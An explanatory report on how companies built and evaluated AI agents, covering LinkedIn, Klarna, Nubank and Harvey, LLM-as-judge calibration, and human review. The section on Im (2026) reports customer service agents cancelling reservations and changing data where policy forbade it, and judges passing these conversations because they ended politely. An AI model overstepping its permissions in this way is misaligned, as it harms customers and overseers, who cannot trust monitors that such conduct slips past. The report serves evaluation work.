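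Masad (2026), in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*, wrote that the code output of Replit's own engineers almost tripled between January and June 2026, while review times did not increase and the figures for product incidents and reversions (changes that engineers had to undo) stayed level. If the incident figure is a total, each piece of code had become much safer, but if it is a rate per change, the number of incidents had nearly tripled too. More code also does not necessarily mean more useful software. Masad still wanted people to set the goals and agents to have clear boundaries for when to seek approval.

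### LinkedIn: from a job description to a list of candidates

LinkedIn announced Hiring Assistant, its first agent, to selected customers in October 2024. *From Pilot to Platform*, the company's talk at Interrupt, described how the agent handles one request. A recruiter looking for an experienced growth marketer describes the job and attaches documents about it, and the agent turns these into a list of qualifications. It tells her it will come back later and searches in the background. When she gets a notification, she opens a list of candidates and reviews them.

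LinkedIn used a supervisor architecture for this and had to solve some practical problems to make it work. The specialised agents may take a long time, run in parallel, or need another agent's output. For instance, a search for marketers can't start properly until the list of qualifications exists.

LinkedIn treated communication between agents as a messaging problem because it already ran a large messaging service for its members. It extended that service so that agents could message one another and users. A queue retries failed messages, so an agent doesn't have to wait for a reply.

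Memory helps the agents do things in the right order. Working memory holds what matters to the current exchange, such as the qualifications for the marketing job. Long-term memory builds up over repeated exchanges with the same person, and might record that a recruiter prefers candidates who have worked at small companies. The agents also have a collective memory, presumably for information that several of them share.

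The agents act through what LinkedIn calls skills, which can be database queries, prompts, calls to other services or other agents. Teams list their skills in a central registry so that others can find them. In the talk's example, the supervisor assigns a sourcing agent to find a mid-level engineer, and the sourcing agent searches the registry for a suitable skill and runs it. The speaker said the design resembled the Model Context Protocol but came before it.

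### LinkedIn's move from Java to Python

LinkedIn had written most of its business software in Java, and it also used Java when it began working with generative AI in late 2022. This worked for simple prompts, but teams wanted to write prompts and evaluations in Python, and new open-source AI tools were hard to try from Java. The company decided to build its AI applications in Python and made a standard framework for them, based on LangChain and LangGraph. It connected the applications to services in other languages through gRPC, a system for calls between programs.

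The speaker said Java engineers picked up the libraries easily and that teams could build non-trivial applications in days instead of weeks. Teams could also switch between models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and models on LinkedIn's own machines by changing a couple of lines of code. More than 20 teams had used the framework, and it supported more than 30 services.

Those numbers are good evidence that the framework was useful inside LinkedIn. The services supported generative AI products of all kinds, so the numbers don't show that LinkedIn had 30 agents. The company had also built its own messaging, memory and observability tools. Its experience therefore supports Chase's account of what makes agents difficult and the usefulness of the open-source libraries, but it is weaker evidence that large companies need to buy LangChain's platforms.

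### Hiring Assistant's results

LinkedIn gave results for Hiring Assistant five months later. Prashanthi Padmanabhan, a vice-president of engineering there, provided them for LeadDev's *How LinkedIn built an AI hiring agent* (2025):

| Measure | Reported change | What would help to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing applications | 48% less | Which recruiters LinkedIn compared, and for how long |
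| Profiles reviewed before a decision | 62% fewer | How many good candidates the agent left out |
| Acceptance of InMail, LinkedIn's paid messages to candidates | 69% higher than with traditional sourcing | The starting rate, since a rise from 10% to 17% and one from 40% to 68% both roughly fit |

The InMail result is the most persuasive because it depends on candidates' responses. If the agent had saved time by producing a short list of poor matches, acceptance would probably have fallen. But recruiters who chose to use a new tool may differ from those who didn't, and may have had easier jobs to fill. None of the measures covers how well the people hired did or whether the agent treated applicants fairly.

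Padmanabhan also described the product as closer to a recommendation agent, with the recruiter taking any real-world action. Ramgopal and Hewlett, two of LinkedIn's technical leads, told the QCon conference in London that recruiters stay involved throughout and can guide it.

LinkedIn had designed its agent to work in the background, but many recruiters preferred to watch it. In trials, people needed help explaining what they wanted, so LinkedIn replaced the open-ended start with questions about the job. Replit had the same problem with two-line prompts. Recruiters may be more willing than Replit's users to answer questions at the start, because a misunderstanding about the job wastes both their time and the candidates'.

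### Klarna: speed, automation and "lower quality"

Chase did not name Klarna in the keynote, and neither LangChain's recap nor the collected transcripts of the conference include a Klarna talk. Klarna became part of the case for agents through LangChain's marketing, particularly a customer story from February 2025.

Klarna's assistant handles questions about payments and refunds, as well as cases that need to go to another department. It uses LangGraph to route each request and adjusts the prompt to the situation, so when a customer asks about a late refund, the prompt isn't full of instructions about declined purchases. According to LangChain's *How Klarna's AI assistant redefined customer support at scale*, the assistant had cut the average time to resolve a query by 80%, automated about 70% of repetitive support tasks and done as much work as 700 full-time staff.

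The story doesn't give the original resolution time behind the 80% reduction, an error rate or a customer satisfaction score, and it doesn't define a repetitive task. These details matter because automating 70% of tasks may not explain an 80% reduction in time. Suppose 100 queries used to take staff ten minutes each, or 1,000 minutes in total. If the assistant now resolves 70 of them instantly and staff still spend ten minutes on each of the other 30, the total falls to 300 minutes, a 70% reduction. To reach 80%, staff would have to get faster too, or the average would have to leave out some of the queries they handle. Either is possible, but they would mean different things to a company thinking of copying Klarna.

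The figure of 700 staff is also hard to attribute to LangChain's products. The story covers the previous nine months, but Klarna had been using the number since about a year before the conference, according to Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. The number is an estimate of workload, not a count of people who lost their jobs.

Ivanova's article came out five days before the keynote. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, had just told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when it organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. This was a serious admission from a company that LangChain was presenting as a success, and the customer story included no measure of service quality.

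Klarna said it was still "AI-first", though, and was not replacing employees who left. The new scheme had started with two freelance workers. The assistant had not necessarily been giving wrong answers, either. The technology writer Gergely Orosz had tested it the year before and found no invented facts, but he was underwhelmed because it recited documents and soon passed him to a person. Short conversations with such a bot would not show that it had solved the customer's problem.

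Siemiatkowski clarified his position within days of the conference. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports him saying that AI often handles basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people do. Customers with complex problems tended to be more satisfied with a skilled person. By then the assistant was doing as much work as 800 staff, so Klarna was expanding its use of AI while hiring people for the harder cases.

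He also conceded that Klarna had not been especially good at automated phone menus and help pages before it introduced the assistant. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from answering simple questions that a better website would have answered. March suggests this is why other companies have struggled to get the same results.

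## How the speakers tested agents and kept people in control

Chase gave a second talk at Interrupt about how to measure quality, which Klarna's customer story had left out. Speakers from Nubank, Harvey, JPMorgan, monday.com, Uber and Cisco explained how their companies tested agents and where they kept people in charge. About six months earlier, LangChain had asked agent builders what stopped them from putting more agents into production. Quality was by far the most common answer, according to Chase (2025) in *Building Reliable Agents: Agent Evaluations*.

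### When to test

An evaluation, or eval, is a repeatable test that scores an agent's output or the steps it took. Chase sorted evals by when they run. An offline eval runs before release, on a fixed set of examples. The kettle shop might collect 200 past conversations, write down what the agent should have done in each, and run the whole set whenever someone changes the prompt or the model. This is worth doing for almost any agent, because it finds mistakes before they reach a customer. Most of the work is in building the set. Chase warned that academic datasets rarely resemble what a product's users ask, and suggested building the set from the product's own traces, correcting the outputs where necessary.

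An online eval scores a sample of live conversations after they happen. It can catch problems that nobody thought to put in the test set, such as questions about a reconditioned kettle with a shorter guarantee. It becomes useful once there is too much traffic for people to read. But it has no correct answers to compare the agent's replies with, and it can't reverse a refund the agent has already paid.

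An in-the-loop eval runs while the agent is working, so the program can block a bad answer or send it back for another try. It adds time and expense to every run. Chase recommended it where mistakes are costly or nobody is waiting for a quick reply, and gave Replit's automatic checks on its agent's code as an example. If the shop pays 1,000 refunds a month of £30 each and 2% are wrong, it loses £600. A check that costs 5p per refund and catches half of the mistakes would save £300 for £50, provided it doesn't block many valid refunds. The same check probably wouldn't be worth running on questions about opening hours.

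### The tools LangChain launched

Developers can score an agent's output with ordinary code. It is cheap to run and gives the same result every time, but it can't check whether an apology sounds sincere. People can, but they are slow. Many developers therefore use an LLM-as-judge, a second model that reads the output and scores it against written instructions.

LangChain's Open Evals is a free collection of ready-made evaluators for common jobs, such as checking code, extracting data from documents or examining the sequence of tools an agent used. Some work as they are, but the LLM judges need instructions specific to the product.

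The company added chat simulations to the collection that day. In a simulation, a model plays the customer, and an evaluator scores the whole conversation. The simulated customer might give an order number only when the agent asks, then mention buying two kettles. A single-message test would miss how the agent handles that. Lyft tests its customer support agents similarly, with simulated users, LLM judges and explicit conditions for launch, according to a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference series.

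The third launch, then in private preview, was a set of LangSmith tools for calibrating judges. A judge has its own prompt, which can be wrong, and Chase said developers often struggled to set one up or trust it. The tools let people score outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts and compare the two sets of scores over time. If the scores diverged, the developer would revise the judge.

### Calibrating a judge

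Suppose staff at the shop label 200 conversations and find that the agent handled 40 of them badly. The judge scores the same conversations and flags 50 as bad, but the staff agree on only 30 of those. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are bad, is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of bad conversations that it flags, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. The F1 score combines the two:

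F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

A judge needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it flagged every conversation, its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be 20% and its F1 only 33%. F1 also differs from accuracy, which is the share of conversations on which the judge agrees with the staff. The judge in the example is 85% accurate, agreeing on 170 of the 200 conversations, but a useless judge that never flagged anything would still be 80% accurate.

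To improve the judge, the shop would read the 30 conversations on which it and the staff disagreed. Perhaps it marks down every refusal of a refund, including the correct ones. The developer rewrites the judge's prompt and tries again, ideally on conversations that nobody used to tune it. Two further versions might do this well:

| Judge | Flagged | Really bad | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
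| First version | 50 | 30 | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| Second version | 40 | 32 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Third version | 51 | 36 | 71% | 90% | 79% |

The third version has a slightly lower F1 than the second but misses four bad conversations instead of eight. A company that cares more about missed mistakes than false alarms would choose it.

Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, made a choice of this kind. Mukhopadhyay (2025), in *Building Reliable Agents: Evaluation Challenges*, said the bank had almost 120 million users and received about 8.5 million contacts a month. Language models handled 60% of chats first according to that transcript, but 16% according to another machine transcript of the same talk, *LangChain Interrupt 2025 Evaluation Challenges*, so the share is uncertain. Nubank had also built an agent that transfers money on spoken, written or photographed instructions. The agent has to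 work out which brother a customer means by "my brother", and whether to send the money today or tomorrow. People couldn't label enough of these requests to keep track of quality.

Nubank's first judge, a simple prompt on the small model GPT-4o mini, had an F1 of 51%. Fine-tuning (training the model further on examples) raised it to 59%, and a new prompt raised it to 70%. Switching to the larger GPT-4o and making more changes to the prompt raised it to 80%, the same as the human labellers. The final version scored 79%, but Mukhopadhyay said the bank preferred it because it caught more of the inaccurate information. A couple of developers did this work in about two weeks.

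This is one of the better-documented results from the conference because it includes a starting point and a human comparison. But the talk didn't cover how many examples there were or how Nubank decided the right answers for scoring its labellers. Even with equal scores, the judge and the labellers may make different mistakes.

### How far to trust a judge

Research since the conference has found that a judge can look better than it is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on three benchmarks. They compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of one means perfect agreement and zero means no better than chance, which is what the judge that never flags anything would get despite agreeing with the staff 80% of the time. On a benchmark of chatbot answers, judges with about 85% raw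 agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. (Ties may account for part of the gap, because the raw figure leaves them out.)

A consistent judge can still be biased. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, two of the judges gave nearly the same verdicts, yet both clearly favoured answers because of their position in the pair. Rankings also changed with the task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another, so a company can't safely choose a judge from a general ranking. The judges largely avoided favouring longer answers, a common fault in earlier models.

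In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied work much closer to the kettle agent's. Customer service agents for a simulated airline and shop handled 2,160 requests. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check of the final database only 56.2% of the time. In 11 cases confirmed by human reviewers, an agent had changed data when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation. The judge passed ten or all 11, apparently because the conversations ended politely. A stronger judge passed six. When Im gave it the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

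A simple rule that used no model caught all 11 cases by checking whether the agent had changed data in a task that called for no change. The sample is small, and the rule relied on the benchmark's advance labels for which tasks call for a change. A real shop doesn't have that information, but it could write code that blocks a refund on a four-year-old kettle.

Im also tested checks during a run, which verified the agent's evidence, asked it to correct rejected changes or handed the case to a person. These checks did not significantly reduce the forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the verification step rejected valid requests because it used a summary that left out the order's status and the customer's login.

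Judges do better with narrow questions. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) scores agents against detailed rubrics. Its judge agreed with a person on about 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other about as often as either disagreed with the person.

A company that knows its judge's error rates can also correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes building those rates into the estimate instead of treating the verdicts as true. The first judge in the table flags 75% of bad conversations and 12.5% of good ones. If it flags 200 of 1,000 live conversations, the best estimate is that 120 are bad, because the judge would flag 90 of those and 110 of the 880 good ones. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on live traffic as on the labelled set.

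### Lawyers and investment experts

Harvey, the legal AI firm, had lawyers write a separate rubric for each test question. In *Building Reliable Agents: Raising the Bar*, Liebald (2025) explained that a rubric might cover the answer's structure and style, the facts it must mention and whether it contains anything made up. Harvey's engineers also split long jobs into steps, such as finding documents, writing the answer and adding citations, so that automated evals could score each one.

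Human preference remained Harvey's best signal. Liebald showed two factually correct answers about a contract clause. Harvey's lawyers strongly preferred the one with more nuance and more detailed definitions, a difference that is hard to score automatically. Harvey regularly shows raters two answers to the same question and asks them to say which they prefer, rate each from one to seven, and explain why.

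When OpenAI gave Harvey early access to GPT-4.1, the model did well on Harvey's own benchmark, and the raters then scored it higher than the existing system. Harvey still ran more tests and had its own staff try it. The staff noticed that the model was much more likely to begin answers with "Certainly!", which did not suit a legal product, and Harvey fixed this before release. Harvey's lawyers helped decide what to launch but did not approve each answer. Customers had to check the answers themselves, with the help of citations.

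JPMorgan's private bank made experts part of its system. *Multi-Agent Frontiers: Building Ask D.A.V.I.D.* (Xue and Odomirok, 2025) described the bank's agent, which answers questions about thousands of investment products. If a financial adviser asks why the bank dropped a fund, a supervisor agent sends the question to a document search agent, and another step adjusts the level of detail to the person asking. An LLM judge then checks whether the answer makes sense, and the system tries again if it doesn't. For complicated analyses, a person supervises as the system runs code that the model has written.

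Xue and Odomirok said that a general model applied to a specialised field usually gets less than half of the answers right. They said better search and prompts can raise that to about 80%, and separate workflows for different kinds of question can raise it to about 90%. They doubted that the last 10% could be fully reached, so the system still consults human experts when needed. The speakers named no test set and did not define a correct answer, so these figures are rules of thumb. They also described much of the product as a goal. LangChain's *The Definitive Guide to Financial Services Agents in Production* later listed the product among production systems and credited it with stronger evaluation and human review.

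### Previews and compounding errors

In *How Monday.com Built Their Digital Workforce with LangGraph*, the head of AI at monday.com, which makes software for managing work on shared boards, said that trust was a bigger barrier than technology. He said users would try out an agent but "froze" when it was about to change a board, because their boards held live data. The company added a preview of the changes, and he said adoption rose sharply, though he gave no figures. Higher adoption would not show that users were catching mistakes in the previews. The company also let users choose how much autonomy to give an agent and gave the agent a way to undo its actions.

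He also warned against using too many agents, because their errors compound. If four agents each succeed 90% of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66% (he said 70%). For all four to succeed 90% of the time, each would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time.

An in-the-loop eval can recover some of the loss. If a check after each step catches half the failures, and one retry works 90% of the time, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time and the whole chain about 80%. That assumes the check never rejects good work, which Im's results make doubtful.

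The calculation doesn't prove that one agent is better than four, since a single agent also has to get each step right. Specialised agents may be more accurate at their own steps, which is why JPMorgan and Cisco used them. The failures also may not be independent, since a wrong order number at the start could spoil every later step, or a later agent might notice the mistake and correct it.

### Uber's fixed checks and Cisco's automated cases

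Uber avoided some model errors by using ordinary code for tasks that didn't need a model. Its talk, *From Pilot to Platform*, presented Validator, a tool that flags security problems and bad practice while engineers write code. One part uses an LLM to compare the code with a list of recommended practices. Another runs a linter, a program that uses fixed rules to find certain faults. Validator can prepare a fix for problems either part finds, and the engineer decides whether to apply it.

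A second Uber tool, AutoCover, writes tests for code. It builds and runs each new test, removes those that fail, and measures coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The speakers said it had raised coverage on Uber's developer platform by about 10%, which they equated to 21,000 hours of engineers' time. Uber can measure coverage directly, but the hours figure depends on how long people would have taken to do the work, and the speakers didn't state what they assumed. Coverage also doesn't show that the tests are right. If the shop's code wrongly allows refunds after four years, a generated test may pass because it checks for the same wrong result.

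Cisco made the largest claim about automation. According to *Multi-Agent Frontiers: Transforming Customer Experience with Cisco*, its customer experience group handled 1.6 to 1.8 million low-priority support cases a year "without human touch at scale", with 60% of them fully automated. That would be about a million cases. The speaker did not extend the claim to all support cases. He also did not define full automation or report how many customers came back with the same problem, so the 60% figure is a claim about workload and gives little evidence of quality.

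Cisco's speaker reported a 20% time saving for staff who handle contract renewals and more than 95% accuracy in assessing which renewals were at risk, but he did not explain how either figure was measured. His advice on evaluation was more useful. Cisco wanted a separate team to hold the test data so that developers would not grade their own work.

### Rare failures and careless approval

A good test set can still miss an uncommon failure. If the kettle agent refunds the wrong customer once in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of including no such case. Rare failures add up when an agent handles many requests. Mukhopadhyay said that Nubank's transfer agent was inaccurate less than 0.5% of the time and loosely put the volume at a few hundred thousand or a few million transactions a day. At 300,000 a day, an error rate of 0.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes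 daily. Nubank asks customers to confirm each transfer, which should stop some of these, but Mukhopadhyay did not make clear whether the 0.5% was measured before or after that step.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Nubank's labellers scored an F1 of only 80%. Staff who approve refunds between other tasks may do worse, especially if the agent is usually right. If 98 of every 100 requests are correct, someone who approves them all without reading will be right 98 times, and nobody will notice until one of the other two causes trouble. A preview helps only if it includes the information the reviewer needs. A reviewer who sees only "Refund £30" could easily approve a mistaken refund that would be obvious if the screen also showed the date of purchase.

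The shop could test its reviewers much as it tests its judge. It could add a few deliberately wrong requests to the queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the reviewers reject. Harvey, JPMorgan and monday.com described no such test of the people who check their agents' work.
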